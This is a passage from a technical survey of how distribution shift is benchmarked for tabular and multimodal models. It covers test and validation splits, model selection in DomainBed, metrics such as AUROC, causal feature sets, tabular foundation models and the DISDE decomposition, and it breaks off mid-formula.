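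Two datasets picked as examples can't show how large the distortion usually is. Part of it may be chance, because rankings on a single dataset vary even between splits of the same kind. When BeyondArena kept only the first outer split of each dataset, the overall ranking barely changed, but on several datasets the models' win rates were off by an average of more than 20 percentage points. Adding splits where rankings were least stable brought the average error below 10 points on every dataset, using about a fifth of the full benchmark's compute. One split per dataset may therefore be enough to rank models over 142 datasets, but not to identify the best model for any one of them.

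The treatment of the group column had a similarly large effect. BeyondArena drops the column when each row has its own label (label-per-sample data) and replaces it with a numerical encoding of the group when all rows in a group share one label (label-per-group data). It tested seven untuned models with and without these steps. Skipping the encoding gave a tau of 0.81 in label-per-group data, while keeping the column gave a tau of 0.43 in label-per-sample data, meaning that six of the 21 pairs of models changed order.

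For both kinds of data, five of the seven models ranked better on average with BeyondArena's preprocessing, but TabPFN-2.6, a tabular foundation model, improved substantially without it. BeyondArena concludes that its main results underrate this model and recommends treating the preprocessing of grouped data as another setting to tune. Using the same preprocessing for every model can favour the models it suits.

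### Random and temporal test splits

Rubachev and colleagues ran a similar comparison between temporal and random splits. For each of TabReD's eight industrial datasets, they created three temporal splits by sliding a window along the data, and three random splits with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. They trained each of four models 15 times on each split: XGBoost, a simple neural network (MLP), the same network with a richer encoding of numbers (MLP-PLR), and TabR, which predicts by looking up similar training rows.

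XGBoost's advantage over the neural networks was smaller under temporal splits than under random splits on six datasets, which cover house prices, cooking times, delivery times, weather, shopping offers and insurance quotes. TabR also looked better under random splits, where it beat the simple network on the cooking and insurance data and beat XGBoost on weather. Scores generally varied more between repeated training runs under the temporal splits.

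On the benchmark's standard temporal split, XGBoost did worse than the simple network on the shopping data, with an AUROC of 0.576 against 0.602. But it kept a clear lead on the weather data, with an error of 1.47 against 1.55.

Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree models may be less robust to change over time, and may do better on random splits partly by exploiting time-based leakage. The first would be a real weakness when conditions change, while the second would mean that random splits overstate the trees' lead. Comparing results on random and time-based splits can't separate the two explanations, because a random split both removes the shift and lets the model train on rows from the test period.

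### Choosing validation data for groups and periods

The inner split determines which model gets tested, although it never produces a reported score. *Beyond IID* tried random inner splits on its grouped and temporal tasks while leaving the outer splits unchanged. The ranking of the models stayed the same, with a tau of 1.00, but their performance dropped. Linear models and LightGBM got significantly worse, while ExtraTrees, which also combines many decision trees, hardly changed.

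The perfect tau is weak evidence that inner splits don't affect rankings. The test covered only these three models and one outer split per dataset, and two random orderings of three models agree one time in six. In one exception, a tuned ensemble of ExtraTrees models beat an untuned LightGBM only with random inner splits, so the tau of 1.00 seems to leave out the untuned versions.

The amount of validation data matters too. For datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, BeyondArena repeats five-fold cross-validation five times, because a search that relies on only a few validation rows tends to pick settings that scored well by chance. In a separate test, all four models did better this way than with a single round of eight folds, and RealMLP, a neural network, gained the most.

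Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that choosing validation rows at random, rather than using the most recent training rows as TabReD does, gave an average relative improvement of 2.17% in scores on TabReD's test data across 11 models. TabReD's choice seems natural for temporal data, since the most recent rows most resemble the future.

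Cai and Ye attribute most of the difference to training lag. Suppose a company has data from 2020 to 2024 and wants predictions for 2025. If it validates on 2024, the model never trains on the most useful year. To measure the effect, they kept the validation and test rows fixed and moved the training period closer to the test period. This improved three neural models by 1.62% on average. The gain was largest, at 2.19%, for ModernNCA, which bases its predictions on similar training rows and so benefits from recent ones.

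The time gap between the training and validation rows had a smaller effect. If the validation period is much closer to the training data than the test period is, validation makes the task look too easy and can favour settings that fail later. Making the training-to-validation gap more like the training-to-test gap, with the training and test rows fixed, gave an average gain of 0.59%.

Cai and Ye therefore propose training on the most recent data and validating on the oldest. In the example, the company would train on 2021 to 2024 and validate on 2020, so that the validation year and the test year are equally far from the training period. This split improved performance by 2.18% over TabReD's split, about as much as choosing validation rows at random did, but with much more stable results. The standard deviation of the scores rose by 17% on average, compared with 154% for random validation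 rows.

The choice of validation data also affected which model came first on the same test data. TabM, an efficient ensemble of neural networks, had the best average rank when the validation rows were chosen at random, but the tree model CatBoost did when they were the oldest rows.

Validating on the past assumes that conditions change at a fairly even pace, so that going back a year resembles going forward a year. Cai and Ye found regular patterns of this kind in TabReD's data, but they report that the result depends heavily on the dataset and is worse when rows are unevenly spread over time. A sudden break, such as the one in September 2008, would violate the assumption.

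These results seem to contradict BeyondArena's finding that random inner splits give worse models, probably because the two studies compared random splits with different alternatives. TabReD permanently sets aside the latest rows. BeyondArena rotates through blocks of time and averages the resulting models, so with eight blocks, seven of the eight models train on the latest block. Its temporal inner split therefore has little of the training lag that Cai and Ye removed.

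BeyondArena runs its foundation models without tuning and gives them all the training rows, including the latest, so a badly chosen inner split would handicap only the tuned models they are compared with.

### Choosing a model when the test environment is new

With several training environments, the builder can also take validation data from whole environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules in DomainBed:

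- Training-environment validation sets aside 20% of each training environment, pools these rows and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
- Leave-one-environment-out validation trains a model for each training environment with that environment held out. It picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the held-out environments, then retrains on all of them. It assumes that training and test environments come from the same population of environments.
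- Test-environment validation, also called oracle selection, picks the settings that do best on data from the test environment. It assumes access to data that a real user would not have.

They don't consider oracle selection a valid way to run a benchmark, but it shows whether the search produced a better model that the other rules missed. To limit the advantage, they allowed each method 20 evaluations on the test environment, one per setting, and did not allow early stopping. They used all three rules to select from the same 20 trained models.

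The table gives average OOD accuracy in percent over DomainBed's seven image datasets, followed by two results for one of them, Colored MNIST.

| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Test-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
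| ERM, Colored MNIST only | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM, Colored MNIST only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |

Changing the rule for choosing settings moved ERM's average by up to 5.1 points, but no method beat ERM by more than a point under any one rule. Researchers who tuned their new method on the test environment and the baseline on training environments could therefore report a two-point gain that came entirely from the tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every domain generalization method come with its own rule for choosing settings, and that researchers label results tuned on the test environment as oracle results.

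The averages depend heavily on one dataset. Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of coloured handwritten digits, accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM loses on average when leave-one-environment-out validation replaces training-environment validation. The average loss on the other six datasets is 0.8 points.

Colored MNIST also shows why ID validation can miss the best OOD model. Suppose a digit's colour matches its label for 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time everywhere. A model that uses colour has 85% ID accuracy and 10% OOD accuracy, while one that uses shape has 75% on both. ID validation therefore favours the colour model. Holding out one training environment for validation doesn't help here, since the colour model still scores at least 80% in either one.

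In DomainBed, the search did produce better models than those chosen by training-environment validation, the usual selection rule. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.2% with oracle selection but 51.8% with training-environment validation. IRM is 12 points ahead of ERM on this dataset with oracle selection, but looks no better than ERM under the usual rule. The comparison under the usual rule describes what a user would get today, while the oracle comparison shows what a better selection rule might recover.

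Leave-one-environment-out validation gives surprisingly poor results for the method that seems closest to real use, probably partly because the datasets have few environments. Colored MNIST has three, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training, which reduces methods such as IRM to ERM. DomainBed's other datasets have at most five training environments. BeyondArena's eight grouped folds, by contrast, leave about seven eighths of the groups in training. A builder with dozens of hospitals can expect leave-environments-out validation to work better than it did in DomainBed.

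Average validation accuracy can also be the wrong criterion for choosing a model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2023) cites earlier work on subpopulation shift in which choosing models by average ID accuracy led to much worse results than choosing them by worst-group accuracy. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels in the validation data, and some methods are claimed not to need such labels.

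### What a pretrained model already knows

Splitting the benchmark data correctly doesn't control what a model learned during pretraining. Image models in DomainBed usually start from supervised pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some test environments also consist of photographs, so the model may already have been trained on similar images and their categories.

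Yu and colleagues looked for this by training models in two ways. Linear probing keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the last layer. Fine-tuning updates the whole network and so makes more use of the training environments. With enough training data, fine-tuning should normally perform better. If linear probing does as well, most of the performance probably comes from pretraining.

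On PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, linear probing reached 97.7% accuracy on photos and fine-tuning reached 97.4%. On sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, linear probing reached only 45.9% and fine-tuning reached 77.1%. The next table gives average OOD accuracy on Office-Home, which contains everyday objects in four styles. Self-supervised pretraining learns from images without their category labels.

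| Network and pretraining | Linear probing (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ViT-B/16, self-supervised (MoCo-v3) | 61.0 | 68.0 |

Linear probing performed best only with supervised pretraining, whichever network was used. Yu and colleagues interpret this as leakage of test information and recommend self-supervised pretraining or training from scratch. The evidence for leakage is indirect. They also cite theoretical work showing that fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features and do worse under a strong shift, which could happen even if the pretraining data contained nothing like the test images. The experiment shows that performance depends on the pretrained features, but it doesn't show exactly what those features contain.

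The choice of pretraining may also affect which training method looks best. Yu and colleagues ranked ten methods and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The ranking with supervised pretraining had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from scratch, while the two self-supervised rankings had correlations of 0.58 and 0.60. RSC, a method that suppresses the features a model relies on most, rose from seventh to second place under both self-supervised versions. Fishr, which aligns gradients across environments, fell from third to eighth and sixth. Correlations over ten methods are imprecise. The new rankings also differ from the old one in their tuning and number of test environments, so pretraining may not explain the whole change.

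The risk is more direct for a tabular model pretrained on real tables. Many benchmarks use public census, credit and hospital data, and the pretraining collection may contain the same tables, including the rows and outcomes of the held-out environment. A grouped split of the benchmark doesn't remove them from the pretraining data. Self-supervised pretraining is also less of a safeguard for tables than for images, whose categories are separate from their pixels. The outcome in a table is another column, so a model that learns by predicting hidden columns may learn to predict the outcome too.

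Developers can reduce the risk by publishing the list of pretraining tables and removing any that overlap with the benchmark. Benchmark builders can use data released after the model was trained, or include a model pretrained only on synthetic tables for comparison. A tabular counterpart to linear probing would be to give the model very few labelled rows. If it still predicts unusually well in the held-out environment, it may be relying on what it learned in pretraining. This would not prove leakage, since pretraining should provide general knowledge about similar tables. That knowledge can be useful to someone who will deploy the same pretrained model, but good predictions that rely on it aren't evidence that the model transfers well from the training environments to a new one.

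### Why one test environment is too few

Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model on several environments. DomainBed usually trains a separate model for each test environment and chooses its settings separately. Researchers can then favour settings that suit that one environment, even if they use test results only to narrow the range of settings before the official search begins.

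Yu and colleagues compared oracle selection with ID validation while varying how many test environments had to share the same settings. On one half of NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed against different backgrounds, the oracle's advantage was 1.26 points when it could choose settings for each environment separately. It fell to 0.84 points when two environments shared the settings and 0.72 when three did. On the other half, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points. Settings that happen to suit one environment are less likely to suit three, so tuning on the test data gives less of an advantage when the test covers several environments. Some advantage remains, however, and average OOD accuracy is also uncertain when there are few test environments.

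The same problem can affect tabular foundation models that run without tuning. Their developers choose an architecture, a set of pretraining tables and a version to release, and they can base these choices on scores from public benchmarks. A developer who repeatedly keeps whichever version scores best on TableShift's Income task is selecting a model for New England, even if the training data contains no rows from the region.

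## Scoring models and comparing training methods

### How the metric changes the gap

Suppose a model detects 90% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 60% of those who don't (its specificity). If a share π of the patients has the disease,

accuracy = 0.9π + 0.6(1 − π)

A model that correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 60% of healthy ones has an accuracy of 69% in a hospital where 30% of patients are ill and 78% in one where 60% are. Its shift gap, the first accuracy minus the second, is −9 points, even though its accuracy on each group is the same in both hospitals. A model that correctly classifies 60% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones would fall from 81% to 72%, a gap of 9 points.

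AUROC doesn't change under pure label shift, because the share of patients who are ill doesn't affect how a random ill patient ranks against a random healthy one. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, also stays at 75% in both hospitals. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, rises from 49% to 77%, so any score built on precision changes with the outcome rate. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) uses such a score for bank fraud, where only about 0.5% of test transactions are fraudulent. Its ID test set was given the same share of fraud as the later transactions, so that a change in the fraud rate would not look like a loss of skill.

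TableShift reports accuracy, which is a poor measure when the outcome is rare. In Childhood Lead, a model could give one child a 20% risk and another a 1% risk. That ranking would be useful to a doctor, but at the usual threshold of 50% the model predicts a normal lead level for both children and gets the same accuracy as one that always predicts a normal level. *Beyond IID* uses AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

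The choice of metric can change which tasks look hard. In TableShift, the accuracy gaps were much larger on HELOC than on Childhood Lead. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) measured AUROC on the same two tasks and found larger losses on Childhood Lead. It tested different models from TableShift's, so the metric may not explain the whole reversal.

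AUROC misses some errors too, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If every risk estimate doubles in a new hospital, the AUROC stays the same, although doctors would treat many more people. AUROC can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose half the patients in one hospital have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, while in another hospital the risks are 40% and 60%. A model that estimates all four risks exactly has an AUROC of 90% in the first hospital and 60% in the second. This is pure covariate shift, and no model could do better. A model trained in the second hospital would reveal this, because its AUROC would be 60% as well.

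A benchmark that publishes sensitivity, specificity and the outcome rate for each environment lets readers calculate the accuracy at any other outcome rate.

### Combining scores from many tasks

A single dataset can dominate an average, as Colored MNIST did in DomainBed. Group DRO's average in DomainBed is 1.5 points below ERM's, mostly because of another dataset, DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. Without DomainNet, the difference is 0.4 points.

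BeyondArena instead uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often one model beats another, with untuned XGBoost set at 1,000. Elo allows comparison across datasets with different metrics, but it doesn't account for the size of each win. A model that wins narrowly on 60 datasets and loses badly on 40 gets a higher rating than its opponent. BeyondArena therefore also reports improvability, which compares a model's error with that of the best model on the same split. The two scores can rank models differently. A user who needs one model for many unknown tasks may care more about improvability because it reflects large failures.

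### Ordinary training in DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalization methods, usually testing each with its own networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight of these methods under the same conditions. They trained 45,900 networks, repeating the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits so that the error bars would include chance variation from tuning.

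ERM's average was within a point of the best method's. It also beat the best published results the researchers had found on four datasets, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. None of these involves environment labels, so earlier papers could have credited a new method with gains that came from a better network or stronger augmentation.

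Some methods did beat ERM on individual datasets. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different environments, reached 69.0% on Office-Home, 1.5 points more than ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that some methods might overtake ERM if they received the same improvements.

### Robust training in TableShift

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on tabular data: three kinds of boosted trees, a simple neural network, five networks designed for tables and ten methods meant to make models robust. They gave each method 100 tuning trials per task and selected settings by ID validation accuracy. No method consistently beat the boosted trees. CatBoost alone had the highest OOD accuracy on six of the 15 tasks, and LightGBM had the highest on two more.

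On Income, DANN fits the earlier pattern of robust methods narrowing the gap between ID and OOD accuracy without raising OOD accuracy. The gap was 0.3 points for DANN and 1.5 for the simple network, but DANN was less accurate both ID (81.5% against 82.8%) and OOD (81.2% against 81.3%).

Gardner and colleagues' per-task scores support the claim about OOD accuracy, but not the claim that gaps generally narrowed. The table averages those scores over the nine tasks with results for domain generalization methods.

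| Method | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3 | 81.8 | 3.5 |
| LightGBM | 84.7 | 80.3 | 4.4 |
| Simple neural network | 83.5 | 79.5 | 4.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.2 | 79.1 | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4 | 77.7 | 4.7 |
| MMD | 82.5 | 77.4 | 5.1 |
| IRM | 80.0 | 74.9 | 5.1 |
| V-REx | 78.6 | 72.0 | 6.6 |

On these tasks, the five robust methods have lower accuracy and slightly wider gaps than the simple network. The different conclusion may come from ASSISTments, where the domain generalization methods have no results and the other models have gaps of about 35 points. Including it would raise the simple network's average gap from 4.0 to 7.1 points and leave the averages of the domain generalization methods unchanged.

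Group DRO trains a neural network, so comparing it with CatBoost changes both the type of model and the training method. The simple network is a fairer baseline, and group DRO scored only 0.4 points lower than it OOD. The type of model can matter far more. When predicting length of stay in intensive care, CatBoost reached 67.4% OOD, while the simple network and group DRO both reached 54.4%. Gardner and colleagues briefly tried robust objectives with more advanced tabular networks and saw no qualitative change.

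V-REx's results may reflect tuning more than the method itself. On Voting and Hospital Readmission, its ID and OOD accuracies exactly match those of a constant prediction. The simple network scored 86.0% OOD on Voting, 10.6 points higher than V-REx. V-REx becomes ordinary training when its penalty weight is zero, so a search that included very small weights should have found something much better than a constant. The range of settings was probably unsuitable, or training failed.

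### Whether causal features transfer better

IRM and several related methods draw on the idea that the causes of an outcome predict it more stably than other correlated variables do. For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, and diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure. Both obesity and blood pressure help predict diabetes, but only obesity is a cause. If the biological mechanism is the same everywhere, a model that uses only causes should keep working when other relationships change.

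Under certain assumptions this is a theorem. Let Q range over all the distributions that could result from changing the inputs while leaving the mechanism that produces y intact. The causal model, with parameters θ_causal, then has the smallest worst-case loss:

θ_causal = argmin_θ max_Q E_Q[ℓ(y, f_θ(x))]

The theorem requires the data to include every direct cause of y. It also concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large changes, so another model may do better when the change is mild.

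Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 tabular tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to select three sets of inputs:

- **Causal features** almost certainly affect the outcome, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue. For diabetes, these are education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
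- **Arguably causal features** add inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Diabetes has 17, including weight, diet and exercise.
- **All features** also include effects of the outcome and unrelated inputs. Diabetes has 25, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

They trained trees, neural networks and robust methods on each feature set, with 50 tuning trials per method. On all 16 tasks, the full set gave the best ID and OOD accuracy, to within the error bars, and the arguably causal set beat the causal set. Compared with the full set, the causal set had a significantly larger gap between ID and OOD accuracy on seven tasks and a smaller one on only one task, where the causal model predicted the same outcome for everyone.

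Many of the sets of causal features were too small to predict outcomes well. For hospital mortality, the set contains five of 7,491 features. On seven of the 16 tasks, models using causal features did little more than predict the majority outcome. The experiment therefore varies the number of features as well as whether they are causal.

To check their selection, Nastl and Hardt removed one causal feature at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Almost none beat the full set. The exception was ASSISTments, where dropping the skill a question tests improved OOD accuracy, even though skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy, so they don't depend on changes in the outcome rate. On the eight tasks where IRM, V-REx and related methods could run, none improved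 on ordinary models with arguably causal features.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the test didn't meet the theory's assumptions. They looked at the three datasets where the full feature set had the largest advantage. Many features labelled causal had the strongest conditional shift, such as race and place of birth for income, and age for public health insurance, while many non-causal features had almost none. With this pattern, the full set should perform better. They suggest that some causal labels are wrong or that unrecorded variables affect both the features and the outcome.

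A third explanation is that another cause changed between environments. The theory guarantees a stable relationship only when a model conditions on all the causes together, so the link between one cause and the outcome can shift even if every label is right.

Machlanski and colleagues also give a simulated example in which the outcome is

y = ax + s b·r + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, b holds their weights and s controls the shift. They train with s = 1. The full model wins if s is still 1 in the test data, and the causal model wins if s is −1. A short calculation shows where the advantage changes hands. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1, the expected squared errors with plenty of training data are

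full model: 1 + (1 − s)²‖b‖²

causal model: 1 + s²‖b‖²

The causal model is better only when s is below ½, so dropping the other features helps only if they lose more than half their predictive strength. The example shows the value of stable features more than the value of causal ones, because r, though labelled non-causal, appears in the equation that generates y.

Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such tables. Their study is strong evidence against choosing inputs by judging which ones are causes, at least for TableShift's kind of data, but it doesn't test whether causal models would fail if all causes were recorded and the shift were severe.

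*When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes the result to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable that differs between environments affects both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose income affects both diet and disease but is missing from the data. A patient's postcode doesn't cause the disease, but it carries information about income, so including it can make predictions more stable. In slides on the same work, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give the following OOD accuracies for Nastl and Hardt's three feature sets.

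| Method | Causal (%) | Arguably causal (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Simple neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the rest changes XGBoost's accuracy by 0.3 points and slightly lowers accuracy for three other methods. These results support keeping every plausible cause much more strongly than they support including every available column.

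### Specialized methods for video, sound and sensors

The most recent large comparison outside tabular data found more mixed results. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ERM and eight specialized methods on data that combine several signals, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, has six datasets and 95 transfers between environments. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random ones, chose the best by validation in the training environments and retrained it with two more random seeds. They trained 7,402 networks in all.

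The next table gives average OOD accuracy for models trained on several environments. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the test environment's own data.

| Task | ERM (%) | Best specialized method (%) | Trained on test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions in new kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 92.8 |
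| Motor faults under new operating conditions (vibration and sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in a new dataset (video, sound and text) | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults. On motor faults, MOOSA gained 8.3 points on average across the four test environments, and between 6.8 and 9.1 in each. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage, but is unlikely to explain such a consistent gain.

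Their finding that no method is best on every task is better supported. MBCD came first on kitchen actions with video and sound but last on motor faults, below ERM. A user with a new kind of data would not have known which method to choose. Most of these methods also change how a network combines its signals. MOOSA, for example, trains the network to reconstruct one signal from another. A gain may therefore come from a better model overall rather than better transfer.

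CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web, reached 91.1% on the human, animal and cartoon videos without training on them, 20 points above the best specialized method. On kitchen actions it reached 33.0%, far below ERM. Pretraining probably helped most where the web contained many examples like those in the test environment.

### Tabular foundation models in BeyondArena

A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many real or synthetic tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the outcomes for the remaining rows, usually without changing its weights. *Beyond IID* compared three untuned tabular foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight tuned models of other kinds on BeyondArena's 142 datasets.

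The foundation models did best on random splits and on datasets with up to 10,000 training rows. At least one foundation model significantly beat every non-foundation model on 50% of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. The non-foundation models won clearly on the remaining 42 datasets. As a group, foundation models trailed on grouped, temporal and large datasets, and on those with many columns or with categorical columns that take many values.

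These properties overlap. Among temporal datasets, 57% have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. A foundation model could therefore do badly on temporal data just because the tables are large. To separate the effects, *Beyond IID* fitted a regression that predicts the rank of the best foundation model from the properties of each dataset. Only two properties were significant, having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split.

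Missing results in the main ranking exaggerate how poorly these models perform on large datasets. BeyondArena didn't run TabPFN-2.6 or TabDPT above 100,000 rows and gave them the score of an untuned random forest. But TabICLv2 and a newer model, TabPFN-3, did run on the 22 large datasets and still fell far behind.

The result for grouped data matters most to someone moving a model to a new hospital, but it is less certain. BeyondArena's preprocessing put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage on grouped data, and the benchmark didn't test fine-tuning, which would adapt a foundation model's weights to the new table. Temporal splits showed no significant effect, but time may still matter, because its effect is hard to separate from that of dataset size with so few small temporal datasets.

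BeyondArena discloses that several of its researchers helped build models in the comparison, including TabPFN-2.6, TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and RealMLP, and that four are affiliated with Prior Labs, which develops tabular foundation models. The weak results on large and grouped data are more credible because they run against the company's interest, but the choice of datasets, preprocessing and competitors still deserves an independent check.

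### Foundation models on TableShift

*LimiX* had already tested foundation models on ten TableShift tasks in 2025, and it reports consistent gains for its larger model, LimiX-16M, on several kinds of problem, including OOD prediction. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, and their settings may have favoured the new model. They limited XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost to 300 trees, which may be too few for the five tasks with more than a million training rows.

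Loza and colleagues later tested nine foundation models, including LimiX, four versions of TabPFN and two of TabICL, on HELOC, Childhood Lead and Voting. They describe their study as the first of its kind, despite the earlier evaluation in *LimiX*. The two studies' results for LimiX can't be checked against each other. Voting is the only task they share, and LimiX needed too much memory for Loza and colleagues to score it there.

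They report AUROC gaps of 0.003 to 0.060 and conclude that all the models get worse under distribution shift. Their plots contradict this, because some gaps are negative, meaning that the model did better in the held-out environment, and the reported range omits them.

Many of the gaps are also too small to separate from chance. The ID test set for Childhood Lead has 1,476 children, of whom only about 43 have a high lead level. With an AUROC near 0.8, the standard error is about 0.04, not much smaller than the largest reported gap. HELOC has 278 ID test rows and a similar standard error. Loza and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few test rows. All the models share those rows, so an unusually easy ID test set would give every model a positive gap. Similar gaps across nine models are therefore much weaker evidence than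 similar gaps across nine independent tests.

Loza and colleagues also compare models by pretraining data. The average gap was 0.019 for models they classify as pretrained on real tables, 0.015 for mixed pretraining and 0.012 for synthetic tables. They put Google's TabFM in the real-data group but describe its training data as entirely synthetic. The mixed group contains only Mitra. The groups also cover different tasks, since TabFM and LimiX have no results on Voting, the task with the smallest gaps. The averages therefore can't show whether real or synthetic pretraining makes a model more robust.

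Their claim that label shift matters most has a similar problem. HELOC is their example of label shift, but Childhood Lead had larger losses. AUROC is also a poor metric for studying label shift, because it doesn't respond to pure label shift.

The study is more informative about computational limits. Mitra accepted at most 10,000 training rows. On Childhood Lead, which has 11,807 training rows and 17 inputs, LimiX could use only a sample of the rows, even on a GPU with 47 GB of memory. These limits also affect accuracy comparisons, because some models learn from fewer rows than others.

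### Whether more training rows help in a new environment

To isolate the effect of dataset size, Rubachev and colleagues varied the number of training rows within each of eight datasets, from 10,000 to about 10 million, and kept the test rows fixed. Comparing separate datasets of different sizes can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in subject, inputs and difficulty. Each larger training set contained all the rows of the smaller ones. In seven of the datasets, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows, such as flights in 2024 after training on 2016 to 2022. In the eighth, the test rows come from new search queries.

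More rows usually improved OOD scores. On many tasks, boosted trees and neural networks kept improving up to the largest training sets, although gains on financial market data largely stopped at about a million rows. Better models remained better as the data grew, so the choice of model still mattered with large training sets.

Foundation models varied more. TabPFN v3.5 and Kumo gained more consistently from extra rows than TabPFN v3 and TabICLv2 did, in some cases up to about a million rows. Both are newer than the models in BeyondArena, whose finding about datasets above 100,000 rows may therefore not apply to them. Some foundation models levelled off or got worse on market data, cooking times and flight delays as the context grew.

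For neural networks, the benefit of more training data depended on which validation rows the researchers used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When the validation rows came from the same side of the time or query split as the test rows, but didn't overlap them, OOD performance generally stayed stable or improved as the training set grew. When the validation rows were ID, more training data improved ID performance but lowered OOD performance on several tasks, starting at around a million rows. LightGBM was also sensitive to the choice of validation rows, but less so.

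Network size helps explain this. Rubachev and colleagues trained networks with about 10,000 to 10 million parameters and found that larger ones did better on ID data, especially with many training rows. On OOD data, increasing the size beyond a moderate level brought little or no consistent benefit. ID validation therefore favours large networks whose extra capacity doesn't help in the new period.

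Here the training rows stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the choice of model. In Cai and Ye's experiment, moving the validation rows also changed the training rows. A builder with plenty of data may be able to set aside some recent rows for validation with little harm to the model, but one with a small dataset may need those rows for training.

Foundation models don't normally use validation rows to choose settings, so users often add those rows to the context. This improved OOD performance, but adding more of the older rows still made predictions worse on some tasks. The study mostly covers changes over time, so its results may not carry over to new hospitals or regions.

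## Finding out what changed between environments

More training data from the old environments helps only if the patterns in it still hold in the new one. Under pure covariate shift, a model may lose accuracy in the new environment and still be about as good as any model could be there. Under conditional shift, improving the model requires outcomes from the new environment or an extra input that explains the difference. The shift gap can be the same in both cases, so a benchmark must include another way to distinguish them.

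### Dividing a drop in accuracy

WhyShift uses DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method that Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky introduced in 2023. DISDE compares a trained model's errors in a training environment, the source, with its errors in a held-out environment, the target. To separate covariate shift from conditional shift, it evaluates the model in both environments on the same mix of inputs.

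Suppose age group is the only input and a model has these error rates:

| Age group | Share of source (%) | Share of target (%) | Error in source (%) | Error in target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 40 and over | 20 | 80 | 20 | 30 |

The model's overall error is 12% in the source and 27% in the target, so the shift gap is 15 points. Part of the gap arises because the target has more older people, whose outcomes are harder to predict in both environments. The rest arises because the error within each age group is higher in the target.

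DISDE compares the two environments on a shared input distribution s(x). If p(x) is the distribution of inputs in the source and q(x) is the distribution in the target, then

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

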